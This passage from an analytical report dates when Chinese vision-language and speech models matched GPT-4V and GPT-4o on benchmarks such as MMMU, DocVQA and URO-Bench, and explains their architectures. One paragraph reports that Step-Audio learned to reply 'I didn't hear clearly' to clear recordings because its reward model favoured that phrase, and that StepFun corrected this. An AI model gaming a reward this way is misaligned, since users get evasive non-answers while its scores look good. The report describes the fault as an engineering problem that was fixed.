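The gap also varied widely by subject. On the 10,500 test questions, Qwen-VL-Max was about one point behind GPT-4V in art and design and in engineering, but 24.5 points behind in business (39.8% to 64.3%). Business accounts for more than a third of the total gap, though it makes up less than a seventh of the questions.

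The closest Chinese model to GPT-4V in the paper's table, as updated in June 2024, is a preview of SenseTime's SenseChat-Vision. It scored 54.6% on the validation questions, 2.2 points below GPT-4V. With only 900 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that gap could be chance. But on the much larger test set, SenseChat-Vision scored 50.3% and GPT-4V scored 55.7%, a gap far too large to be chance. Most developers report only the validation score, so a reported match on MMMU can easily be weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems.

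In the available scores, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4V's 56.8% is InternVL2-Pro, which OpenGVLab released on 4 July 2024. The project's web page, *InternVL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), lists its score as 62.0%, while OpenGVLab's own test program gave 58.9%. The model card *InternVL2 Llama3 76B* describes differences between test programs as normal, but the 3-point gap here is larger than the margin by which some of these models beat GPT-4V.

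People had to apply for access to InternVL2-Pro. The largest downloadable version scored 55.2% on one program and 58.2% on the other, so it is unclear whether it matched GPT-4V. Alibaba's downloadable *Qwen2-VL* (2024) clearly matched GPT-4V that autumn, scoring 64.5%.

MMMU also partly measures a model's ability with text. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) introduced a harder version partly because language models could answer some of the original questions without the pictures, or guess from the answer options. Chinese models may therefore have spent some of the time they took to match GPT-4V on MMMU catching up with GPT-4 in text.

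### The lag for each skill

| Skill | First Chinese match with GPT-4V's original score | Date | Days from demonstration | Days from rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in documents | Qwen-VL-Plus, 91.4 against 88.4 | 28 November 2023 to 18 January 2024 | 259–310 | 64–115 |
| Text in photographs | Qwen-VL-Max, 79.5 against 78.0 | 18 January 2024 | 310 | 115 |
| Charts | Qwen-VL-Max, 79.8 against 78.5 | 18 January 2024 | 310 | 115 |
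| Questions in Chinese | Qwen-VL-Max, 75.1 against 73.9 | 18 January 2024 | 310 | 115 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-VL-Max, 51.0 against 49.9 (a tie) | 18 January 2024 | 310 | 115 |
| Mathematics, by a wider margin | InternVL 1.5, 53.5 against 49.9 | 18 April 2024 | 401 | 206 |
| Infographics | InternVL, 75.7 against 75.1 | 28 April 2024 | 411 | 216 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | InternVL2-Pro, 62.0 against 56.8 | 4 July 2024 | 478 | 283 |

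The date for documents is a range because the November date comes from a leaderboard entry. The release notes show that Qwen-VL-Plus was publicly available by 18 January, but not whether it was available on the day of the entry. Qwen-VL-Plus also beat GPT-4V on text in photographs, so the date for that task could be a little too late.

Chinese models matched GPT-4V on most of these skills about two to seven months after its rollout, and on MMMU after a little over nine months. The rollout is the better starting point for MMMU and mathematics because nobody published GPT-4V's scores on those tests until late 2023.

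The row for Chinese is the least satisfying because MMBench-CN asks its questions in Chinese but doesn't mainly test reading Chinese characters in a picture. GPT-4V was weak at non-Roman scripts, and Qwen-VL had trained on Chinese text in images, so Qwen-VL may well have read a Chinese street sign better than GPT-4V on the day GPT-4V reached ChatGPT users. That would make the lag negative.

Including specialised systems would change the first row too. OpenAI's March 2023 table lists ERNIE-Layout 2.0, a document model from the Chinese company Baidu, at 88.4% on DocVQA, the same score as GPT-4. That model had been trained specifically for the benchmark. Chinese developers took until the winter to get that score from a general model that could also discuss everyday photographs.

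### If the target is a later GPT-4V

The GPT-4 Turbo with vision that developers got in November 2023 doesn't seem to have set a higher standard for Chinese models to match on documents. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) tested it on DocVQA, and its results looked poor next to the published ones. It did better when it also received the text from a separate text-recognition program.

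For the other skills, the table shows whether the date of the first match would change if GPT-4V had scored 2 or 5 points higher.

| Skill | Original score | 2 points higher | 5 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in documents | November 2023 to January 2024 | no change | July 2024 |
| Charts | January 2024 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Questions in Chinese | January 2024 | by April 2024 | by April 2024 |
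| Mathematics | January 2024 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | July 2024 | July 2024 | July 2024, on one of two test programs |

If GPT-4V's scores were only 2 points higher, Qwen-VL-Max would no longer match it on three benchmarks, and InternVL models would be the first to do so, up to three months later. The January dates are therefore sensitive to small changes in GPT-4V's scores. The date for document understanding is less sensitive, since Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max both beat GPT-4V's original score by at least 3 points.

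The lag behind a later version of GPT-4V should be counted from that version's release. If the November version had scored 2 points higher on charts, InternVL 1.5 would have matched it 164 days after the November API release. Counting from the September rollout would give 206 days.

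## Dating Chinese vision-language models against GPT-4o and later US models

OpenAI announced and released GPT-4o's image input on the same day, 13 May 2024, so there is only one start date for measuring the lag. Chinese models had already reached some of GPT-4o's scores for reading text by then. They took about four months to match it on video and seven months or more on college-level questions.

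### Documents and charts

GPT-4o scored 92.8% on DocVQA and 77.4% on TextVQA, which test how well a model reads text in documents and photographs. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max had scored 93.1% and 79.5% in January 2024, 116 days before GPT-4o, so the lag on both tests is −116 days. The DocVQA scores are close enough to count as a tie. On TextVQA, GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4V, so it hadn't improved on the earlier model.

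A Chinese model first clearly beat GPT-4o on documents when OpenGVLab released the InternVL2 series on 4 July 2024, 52 days after GPT-4o. The model card *InternVL2 Llama3 76B* reports that the 76-billion-parameter version scored 94.1% on DocVQA. That version also beat GPT-4o on charts (88.4% to 85.7%) and Chinese culture (81.0% to 71.2%). The card's comparison on science diagrams is unfair to InternVL2 because it uses InternVL2's score with parts of the diagrams masked (87.6%) but GPT-4o's score without masking (94.2%). With masking, GPT-4o scored 84.6%.

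On the project's web page, Chen and colleagues at OpenGVLab described InternVL2-Pro's 62.0% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, as matching leading closed models like GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored 69.1%.

### How Qwen2-VL keeps a picture's own resolution

Alibaba's next model, *Qwen2-VL*, came in three sizes, with language models of 1.5, 7.6 and 72 billion parameters. All three use the same 675-million-parameter vision encoder. The largest became available for download in September 2024.

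InternVL cuts a picture into tiles of a fixed size. Qwen2-VL has no tiles, and the number of tokens depends on the size of the picture. For a picture 800 pixels wide and 1,300 high, it works like this:

1. The program rounds the width and height to multiples of 28 pixels, here 812 by 1,288.
2. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 pixels a side, 58 across and 92 down, or 5,336 in all.
3. A small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, leaving 29 × 46 = 1,334.
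4. The program adds a marker at each end, for a total of 1,336.

InternVL 1.5 needed 1,792 tokens for the same picture. An icon 224 pixels square takes only 66 tokens in Qwen2-VL.

The encoder also needs each patch's position. The original encoder stored position codes for one fixed grid, and these don't work for a picture with more rows than the grid. Alibaba replaced them with codes that the encoder computes from a patch's row and column, which work for a grid of any size.

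Alibaba tested the change on the 7-billion-parameter version by comparing native resolution with fixed numbers of tokens:

| Tokens per picture | Infographics (%) | OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | MMMU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 28.9 | 572 | 53.3 |
| 576 | 65.7 | 828 | 52.8 |
| 1,600 | 75.0 | 824 | 52.9 |
| 3,136 | 77.3 | 786 | 53.4 |
| Native resolution (1,924 on average) | 75.9 | 866 | 53.4 |

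Native resolution gave the best OCRBench score. OCRBench contains many tiny pictures, and Alibaba thinks enlarging them too much makes them unlike anything in the training data. Native resolution did slightly worse on infographics than the largest fixed setting, but used 39% fewer tokens.

In the MMMU column, giving the model 49 times as many image tokens made almost no difference. Alibaba says this is because reasoning limits the score more than resolution does, which fits the earlier evidence that Chinese models were slow to match GPT-4V on MMMU because of their language models.

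### Position codes for time, height and width

A language model normally gives each token one position number, based on its place in the sequence. This suits text but not pictures. In a picture 29 tokens wide, a token and the one directly below it are neighbours, yet their position numbers differ by 29.

Qwen2-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. Alibaba calls this method M-RoPE, after rotary position embedding (RoPE), the usual method for encoding a single position number. RoPE treats the entries of a token's vector in pairs, as points on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and that difference depends on how far apart the tokens are. M-RoPE rotates some pairs according to time, some according to height and the rest according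 to width.

Suppose a prompt has five text tokens, then a picture of 8 by 8 tokens, then more text. Leaving out the markers, the numbers are:

| Part of the prompt | Time | Height | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five text tokens | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Picture | 5 | 5 to 12 | 5 to 12 |
| Next text token | 13 | 13 | 13 |

For text, M-RoPE's three position numbers are always equal, so it works just like ordinary RoPE. In a video, the time number increases from frame to frame. M-RoPE starts the text after the picture at 13, while ordinary numbering would start it at 69. Smaller numbers should help with long videos because positions are less likely to fall outside the range used in training. Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL on at most 16,384 tokens per video, and the largest version still performed well with 80,000.

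Alibaba also compared M-RoPE with ordinary RoPE in a small model built on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. M-RoPE raised scores on three video tests by 0.8, 2.1 and 2.4 points. The largest gain was on MathVista, where the score rose from 39.2% to 43.4%. Document reading hardly changed. M-RoPE seems to have helped at least as much with locating things in a diagram as with video, which the paper emphasises. Its effect on the 72-billion-parameter model is unknown.

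### Matching GPT-4o on video and college-level questions

The table gives the makers' scores for the largest downloadable model in each series. A dash means the makers' tables used here include no score.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-4o | InternVL2 76B | Qwen2-VL 72B | InternVL 2.5 78B | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA: documents | 92.8 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 95.1 | – |
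| MathVista: mathematics with figures | 63.8 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| MATH-Vision: competition mathematics | 30.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 32.2 | 38.1 |
| OlympiadBench: olympiad mathematics and physics | 25.9 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 | – |
| Video-MME: video, without subtitles | 71.9 | 61.2 | 71.2 | – | – |
| BLINK: basic visual perception | 68.0 | 56.8 | – | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| MMMU: college-level questions | 69.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
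| MMMU-Pro: harder version of MMMU | 51.9 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 48.6 | 51.1 |

Qwen2-VL roughly tied with GPT-4o on one video test, scoring 0.7 points lower without subtitles and 0.6 points higher with them (77.8% to 77.2%). On another, EgoSchema, it scored 77.9% to GPT-4o's 72.2%. InternVL2 scored much lower on video, partly because OpenGVLab showed it only 16 frames from each video, while Alibaba allowed Qwen2-VL up to 768. OpenAI did not give ChatGPT users live video until December 2024, so Qwen2-VL was matching a video ability that OpenAI had not yet fully released.

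InternVL 2.5 was the first of these models to reach GPT-4o's MMMU score, in December 2024. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the higher of InternVL 2.5's scores from direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning added 3.7 points, and without it the model would have scored 66.4%, below GPT-4o. InternVL2 76B also did better with step-by-step reasoning, reaching 62.7%, 4.5 points above the better of its two earlier scores.

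Qwen2.5-VL followed on 26 January 2025, according to AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores. Alibaba had rebuilt the encoder and, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), increased the training data from 1.2 trillion to about 4 trillion tokens. Alibaba also changed the position codes for video. Qwen2-VL numbered the frames in order, so five steps could cover two seconds or twenty, depending on the video's sampling rate. Qwen2.5-VL bases the numbers on actual time, which lets the model learn how long things take.

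InternVL 2.5 78B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B have very different encoders, but both use a Qwen2.5 language model of 72 billion parameters. Their MMMU scores differ by 0.1 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because training data and methods also differed, but the small gap is what one would expect if the language model largely determines the score.

The dates against GPT-4o's original scores are:

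| Skill | First Chinese match | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in photographs | Qwen-VL-Max | 18 January 2024 | −116 days |
| Documents | Qwen-VL-Max (a tie) | 18 January 2024 | −116 days |
| Documents, by a wider margin | InternVL2 | 4 July 2024 | 52 days |
| Charts | InternVL2 | 4 July 2024 | 52 days |
| Mathematics with figures | InternVL2 (a tie) | 4 July 2024 | 52 days |
| Mathematics with figures, by a wider margin | Qwen2-VL | September 2024 | about 4 months |
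| Video | Qwen2-VL (a tie) | September 2024 | about 4 months |
| MMMU | InternVL 2.5 (a tie) | December 2024 | about 7 months |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL (a tie) | 26 January 2025 | 258 days |

None of these models had matched GPT-4o on BLINK, and InternVL 2.5 scored less than half as high as GPT-4o on OlympiadBench. By then, OpenAI had also released a newer version of GPT-4o, in August 2024. AI Stats lists that version at 72.2% on MMMU, about two points higher than InternVL 2.5 or Qwen2.5-VL.

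### What human raters found in Hong Kong

Nearly all the scores above come from the models' makers. A team led from the University of Hong Kong ran its own tests in Chinese, with human judges, on 17 Chinese and US models available in early 2025. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the tests in *Seeing and Understanding*.

The team assembled about 400 pairs of pictures and questions. It wrote many of the questions and took others from the 2024 Chinese school entrance exams, which were too recent for most models to have trained on. It designed the questions so that a model would need the picture to answer. Twenty trained raters scored the free-form answers from 1 to 7, with at least three raters for each answer. The team then converted the results to a 100-point scale.

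| Model | Perception | Reasoning | Aesthetics and creativity | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 75.1 | 66.1 | 82.6 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 72.9 | 61.1 | 75.4 | 52.6 |
| Step-1V (StepFun) | 71.9 | 55.9 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| Hunyuan-Vision (Tencent) | 69.0 | 57.9 | 75.0 | 43.3 |
| InternVL2 40B | 68.9 | 52.0 | 79.9 | 43.9 |
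| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.2 | 54.0 | 75.1 | 63.0 |

Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous model, on every measure except safety, but lost to GPT-4o on all four. The makers' own tables are more flattering. On MMBench-CN, a multiple-choice test in Chinese, InternVL2 40B beat GPT-4o by 86.5% to 82.1%, but in the Hong Kong evaluation it was 14 points behind in reasoning. Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model can explain its answer. InternVL's developers found a similar weakness on WildVision, which uses real users' questions. InternVL 2.5 78B scored 71.4% and GPT-4o 80.6%, though GPT-4o was also the judge and might have preferred its own style.

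Chinese models did lead on some tasks. Qwen-VL-Max and InternVL2 were best at recognising Chinese characters, and Qwen-VL-Max was the only model to average more than 60% across six school subjects. Chinese models were also better at explaining memes that depend on Chinese puns.

The test doesn't show whether Chinese models had caught up by early 2025, because it used InternVL2 rather than InternVL 2.5, and a version of Qwen-VL-Max whose label, 0809, suggests it dates from August 2024. All the raters were in China, which probably favoured the Chinese models if it affected the results.

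A related report from the team covered 20 models in 2025. GPT-4o and Claude again came first and second. Qwen-VL, Hailuo AI (an assistant from the Chinese company MiniMax, tested with internet access) and Step-1V came third, fourth and fifth when safety was left out. Qwen-VL fell to sixth when safety was included.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues ranked a later group of models, including GPT-5, in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, in its thinking mode, scored 85%, against 84% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. This seems to be independent but weak evidence that Doubao matched GPT-4o in reasoning, because many of the questions may need little help from a picture. One entry that appears to be Llama 3.3 70B, which can't take images, scored 76%, a point more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

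### The Qwen3.5 generation and Seed 2.0

Alibaba published the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* in November 2025. The next models to appear in AI Stats' list of MMMU scores are Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Seed 2.0, which comes from the ByteDance team behind Doubao's models. The developers reported most of the scores themselves.

| Model | Country | Date | MMMU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 5 June 2025 | 82.0 |
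| GPT-5 | US | 7 August 2025 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | US | 13 November 2025 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 24 November 2025 | 80.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 14 February 2026 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 16 February 2026 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | China | 24 February 2026 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | China | 1 April 2026 | 86.0 |

By these figures, Seed 2.0 Pro passed GPT-5's score after 191 days and equalled GPT-5.1's after 93. Both are upper limits on how long Chinese models took, because the list leaves out some of them, including Qwen3-VL. The list also has no new MMMU result for a US model released after November 2025, so it can't show how Seed 2.0 and Qwen3.6 compared with their US contemporaries. It ends in April 2026, before Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8.

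The lag fell from about seven months for GPT-4o to about three for GPT-5.1. Some of that drop probably reflects rapid progress, but by then MMMU could hardly measure a lag.

### Why MMMU no longer separates the leaders

A score of 85% on MMMU's 900 validation questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of more than 3 points. Qwen3.6 Plus, Seed 2.0 Pro, GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 397B and GPT-5 are within 1.8 points of one another. Their order therefore means very little, and which Chinese model appears to match a US model first could easily be due to chance.

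Harder tests can separate models that tie on MMMU. In late 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less than a point apart on MMMU, but on CharXiv's reasoning questions, which are about charts from scientific papers, Claude scored 60.2%, GPT-4o 47.1% and InternVL 2.5 78B 42.4%. InternVL had tied with GPT-4o on MMMU, but it trailed GPT-4o by 14.3 points on OlympiadBench and by 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro, which offers ten answer options and puts some questions inside the image.

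Other tests are meant to separate a model's visual ability from its knowledge. *MathSight* (2025) gives university-level mathematics problems to Qwen3-VL and to Qwen3, a text-only model built on the same language model. The difference between their scores indicates how much Qwen3-VL gains from seeing the figures. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and other models on standard computer-vision tasks, such as finding objects and estimating how far away things are, rather than on exam questions.

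The most recent Hong Kong test also found a difference that no longer showed up on MMMU. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models (2026)*, tested 28 models on perception, reasoning, aesthetics and safety, using new questions designed to prevent cheating. All the models were good at basic recognition. Several Chinese models ranked in the top tier worldwide, and they did especially well on safety in Chinese, where Qwen-VL-Max and Hunyuan-Vision had been weak a year earlier. But the international models were still clearly better at logical reasoning. Chinese models therefore still lagged in vision in 2026, at least on questions that require reasoning about a picture.

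## Dating Qwen-Omni and Step-Audio against GPT-4o's voice

By December 2024, anyone could download a Chinese speech-to-speech model, GLM-4-Voice. That was less than eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and at most about three months after most paying ChatGPT users got its voice. Matching GPT-4o's quality took longer. Leaving aside ByteDance's Doubao, no Chinese developer reported a model scoring higher than GPT-4o in spoken conversation until Step-Audio 2 in July 2025, and that model was ahead only in Chinese.

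| Model | Date | Parameters | Speech-to-speech? | Can the user interrupt? | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-Voice (Zhipu AI) | by December 2024 | 9 billion | yes | not described | weights |
| Step-Audio (StepFun) | February 2025 | 130 billion | only on the input side | yes, using a separate detector | weights |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (Alibaba) | March 2025 | 7 billion | yes | the model itself does not decide | weights and API |
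| Step-Audio 2 (StepFun) | July 2025 (report) | fewer than 130 billion | yes | yes, as in Step-Audio | open source |

### GLM-4-Voice

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University made GLM-4-Voice by training an existing text model further on speech. To turn sound into tokens, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024, *GLM-4-Voice*) added a layer inside the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper. The layer replaces each short stretch of sound with the closest match from a fixed list. It produces 12.5 tokens, or 175 bits, for each second of speech, so each token carries 175 / 12.5 = 14 bits, enough to pick one of 2^14 = 16,384 entries.

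The model answers by alternating between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, starting with text. The 26 speech tokens last about two seconds. Thirteen text tokens usually take longer than that to say, so the model has the words before it has to pronounce them. The part that turns speech tokens into sound works in blocks of 10 tokens, or 0.8 seconds, so the first sound can start after 13 + 10 = 23 tokens, before the written answer is complete.

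Before its chat training, the model answered more questions correctly in text than directly in speech. It got 64.7% right in text and 50.7% in speech on Llama Questions, a set of spoken factual questions, and 39.1% and 26.5% on TriviaQA, a trivia test. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a speech chatbot still needs text guidance to give intelligent answers.

GLM-4-Voice counts as speech-to-speech because a single network takes in and produces speech tokens, without a separate recogniser transcribing the user's words first. Its developers didn't compare it with GPT-4o, which they used only as a judge. GPT-4o gave GLM-4-Voice's answers to general questions an average score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for Moshi, a full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai.

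### Step-Audio: speech in, text out

Step-Audio is more than ten times as large as GLM-4-Voice, but it is not a complete speech-to-speech model. It takes in speech and outputs text, which a separate decoder converts to speech.

*Step-Audio* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) describes two tokenizers that run side by side on the user's speech. One produces 16.7 tokens a second and mainly captures the sounds of the language, while the other produces 25 a second and captures meaning and some of the character of the voice. The program merges the two streams in groups of five tokens, two from the first and three from the second, and each group covers 0.12 seconds. In a test with a small model, using both tokenizers instead of the second alone cut the character error rate in speech recognition from 25.5% to 18.4%.

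The language model reads these tokens and writes its reply as ordinary text. A decoder with 3 billion parameters then turns the text into speech tokens, and two more networks turn those into sound. When a user sighs and says "great" about a cancelled flight, the sigh reaches Step-Audio's language model, which would not happen in a cascade, so the model can write a sympathetic reply. However, the decoder works from the written reply and any instructions about tone, so it can sound sympathetic only if those call for it.

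After its first round of training, StepFun's model could already hold a conversation with audio input and output. StepFun decided against using it that way because good recordings of spoken dialogue were scarce and a separate decoder gave better control over the pitch and character of the voice.

Step-Audio also keeps earlier turns of the conversation as transcripts, because speech takes about 14 times as many tokens as the same words in text. This reduces the compute needed for long conversations, but the transcripts don't preserve the user's tone of voice.

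To reduce the delay, Step-Audio starts preparing a reply whenever the user pauses. If a user who wants a train to Shanghai stops to check a calendar, it prepares "Which day?" but doesn't play it. When the user adds "Friday", it discards that reply and prepares another. About 40% of these early replies are usable, and StepFun estimates that the method saves about half a second per response. If the user speaks while Step-Audio is talking, a voice detector picks up the speech and the system switches to the new input. Step-Audio is therefore half-duplex with interruptions, like GPT-4o, although the paper's conclusion mentions "full-duplex coordination".

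Training Step-Audio also produced a fault that a text model wouldn't have. Human raters preferred "I didn't hear clearly" as a reply to muffled recordings. The reward model, which learns to predict the raters' preferences, then scored that phrase highly even when the recording was clear, so Step-Audio learned to use it in reply to clear recordings too. StepFun added examples in which the phrase was the wrong answer to a clear recording.

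StepFun compared Step-Audio only with other open models. It reported 81.0% on Llama Questions, against 64.7% for GLM-4-Voice, but its own score came from a version of the test in which it had corrected some errors. GPT-4o again appears only as a judge, so these results can't show whether Step-Audio matched it.

### Why Step-Audio 2 generates audio tokens

In Step-Audio 2, the language model itself produces the audio tokens. According to *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), an encoder turns the user's speech into vectors, and an adaptor reduces them to 12.5 a second. The language model takes in these vectors directly and outputs text and audio tokens in a fixed ratio, much as GLM-4-Voice does. Two small networks then turn the audio tokens into sound.

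StepFun made the change so that the voice could respond better to emotion and speaking style. The network that processes a user's sigh now also generates the sounds of the reply, so it can produce a gentle tone without describing one in words. Step-Audio 2 also keeps earlier turns as audio, so later replies can draw on the user's tone of voice.

StepFun had already built a model that produced audio tokens, Step-Audio-AQAA, in June 2025. It got 36.9% right on StepFun's own test of what a model can tell from a recording besides the words, such as the speaker's emotion or background sounds, while Step-Audio 2 got 83.1%. StepFun had trained Step-Audio 2 not only to produce audio tokens but also to describe voices and surroundings in detail and reason briefly about them before replying, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

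GPT-4o got 43.5% on the same test, but this probably understates what it could detect. On questions about the speaker's gender it got 18%, much worse than guessing. It may well have refused to answer, as OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to do with similar questions about photographs. Each of the 11 categories has only 50 recordings, so the score for each has a standard error of up to 7 points.

### A spoken question in Qwen2.5-Omni

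Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni is an omni-modal model, meaning it takes text, images, audio and video as input and responds in text or speech. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo et al., 2025) describes its two parts, a Thinker that generates text and a Talker that generates speech.

Suppose a user points a phone's camera at a kettle. Four seconds into the video, the kettle clicks, and the user asks, "What was that click?"

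1. While the user is still talking, the encoders turn the sound and the pictures into vectors, one chunk at a time, and the Thinker processes each chunk. Only the last chunk is left to process when the user stops.
2. The model arranges the vectors in two-second chunks, so that the click sits next to the pictures of the kettle from the same two seconds.
3. The Thinker writes the first text token of its answer, perhaps "That".
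4. The Talker receives this token together with the Thinker's hidden state, and starts producing speech tokens.
5. Another network turns the speech tokens into sound. It needs a block of several tokens before it can begin.

After that, all three networks work at once: the Thinker is still writing the end of the sentence while the user hears the beginning.

The hidden state is the vector from which the Thinker picks its next token, and it contains more information than the token does. If an answer begins with "Oh", for example, the hidden state may indicate whether the word is sympathetic or amused, which the text alone doesn't show. The Talker can therefore use a suitable tone before the Thinker has generated the rest of the sentence. Step-Audio's decoder had no access to its language model's hidden states.

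To match the click to the right picture, the model also needs the time of each. Qwen2-VL already gave every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. Qwen2.5-Omni ties the time number to elapsed time and uses the same scale for sound and pictures. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's next version of the method, sets one step at 80 milliseconds. The click, 4 seconds into the video, therefore gets the time number 4 / 0.08 = 50, as does the frame from the same moment.

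### The delay before the first sound

Alibaba gave no total for this delay in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it did for Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025. The figures are for one user asking a question by voice:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| Processing the last piece of the user's speech | 72 |
| Thinker's first text token | 88 |
| Talker's first speech token | 57 |
| Adding acoustic detail to that token | 14 |
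| Turning it into sound | 3 |
| Total | 234 |

The 234-millisecond total isn't comparable to GPT-4o's best response time of 232 milliseconds, though the numbers are close. Alibaba calls its figure theoretical, and it is exactly the sum of the five steps, so it includes no time for the network connection or endpoint detection. The delay grows to 1.17 seconds when six people use the same machine, and a question with video takes 0.55 seconds even with one user.

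Most of the gain over Qwen2.5-Omni comes from the last step. Qwen2.5-Omni had to collect a block of speech tokens before it could make any sound, while Qwen3-Omni can turn a single token into 80 milliseconds of speech immediately. It then takes about 38 milliseconds to produce each further 80 milliseconds of speech, so playback continues without gaps.

### Does a model reason as well from speech as from text?

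A speech model could answer quickly and in a pleasant voice, but less accurately than the text model inside it. Xu and colleagues tested this with spoken versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They reported that Qwen2.5-Omni did about as well with speech as with text, but the text scores came from Qwen2-7B, an older text model. If Qwen2.5-Omni would have scored higher than Qwen2-7B on the written questions, then it does worse with speech than with text.

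Comparing a model with itself is fairer. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* allows this for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows easily checked instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model | Written instructions (%) | Spoken instructions (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Omni | 81.0 | 77.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking version | 85.1 | 80.6 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 76.0 | −7.9 |

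Qwen3-Omni's IFEval score seems to have dropped less than GPT-4o's when the instructions were spoken instead of written. The comparison is rough, because the spoken test may not include all the written instructions, and the two GPT-4o scores come from different versions of the model. IFEval also tests instruction-following more than reasoning.

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) still describes a "substantial gap" between the quality of answers to spoken and written questions partway through training. To address this, Alibaba asked the model the same question in both forms. It then trained the model to answer the spoken question with its answer to the written one, which was usually better.

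### Results against GPT-4o

The most useful comparison comes from StepFun, which ran GPT-4o, Step-Audio 2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni on URO-Bench, a test of spoken conversation. StepFun used an API version of Qwen-Omni dated 26 March 2025.

| URO-Bench (scores out of 100) | GPT-4o | Qwen-Omni | Step-Audio 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, basic | 78.6 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Chinese, advanced | 67.1 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
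| English, basic | 84.5 | 70.6 | 83.9 |
| English, advanced | 67.5 | 51.0 | 66.1 |
| Chinese, advanced: oral conversation only | 70.2 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
| English, advanced: oral conversation only | 78.5 | 49.4 | 66.3 |

Step-Audio 2 had a clear lead on the basic Chinese tasks and came close to GPT-4o on the other three averages. The last two rows cover the part of the advanced test most concerned with speaking, including naturalness and emotion, where GPT-4o won by 5 points in Chinese and 12 in English. Step-Audio 2 made up the difference in understanding and reasoning. Someone who wanted spoken conversation like ChatGPT's might therefore have found Step-Audio 2 disappointing, especially in English.

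StepFun tested a June 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the one ChatGPT users got in September 2024. If OpenAI improved the model in between, Step-Audio 2 was compared with a stronger model, and a Chinese model might have matched the original GPT-4o earlier. The March 2025 Qwen-Omni was so far behind that it probably trailed the original too.

Qwen2.5-Omni was also well behind GPT-4o in Alibaba's own figures. On VoiceBench, a test of answers to spoken questions and instructions, it scored 73.6 and GPT-4o scored 86.8. Qwen3-Omni nearly matched GPT-4o with 85.5, and its thinking version passed it with 88.8. The thinking version takes time to work through a problem before answering, so it isn't a direct replacement for a model that replies in a third of a second. These VoiceBench scores cover only the text of the answers, not the voice.

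Chinese models did better at understanding sounds in general. Alibaba and StepFun both report that Qwen2.5-Omni beat GPT-4o on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and everyday noises. The margin is 3 points in Alibaba's later table (65.5% to 62.5%) and 13 in StepFun's (71.5% to 58.1%). The smaller margin is probably more reliable because both scores come from Alibaba's table, whereas StepFun copied Qwen2.5-Omni's score from Alibaba and measured GPT-4o's itself.

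In speech recognition, the gap between Step-Audio 2 and GPT-4o depends heavily on the language tested. StepFun compared Step-Audio 2 with GPT-4o Transcribe, OpenAI's transcription version of GPT-4o. In English, Step-Audio 2 got 3.1% of words wrong and GPT-4o Transcribe got 4.5%. In Chinese, they got 3.1% and 14.1% of characters wrong, and in the Shanghai dialect, 17.8% and 89.6%. For speakers of Chinese dialects, a Chinese model was probably ahead well before any general test showed a match.

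### The lag for each milestone

The sources give most dates only to the month, so the lags are approximate.

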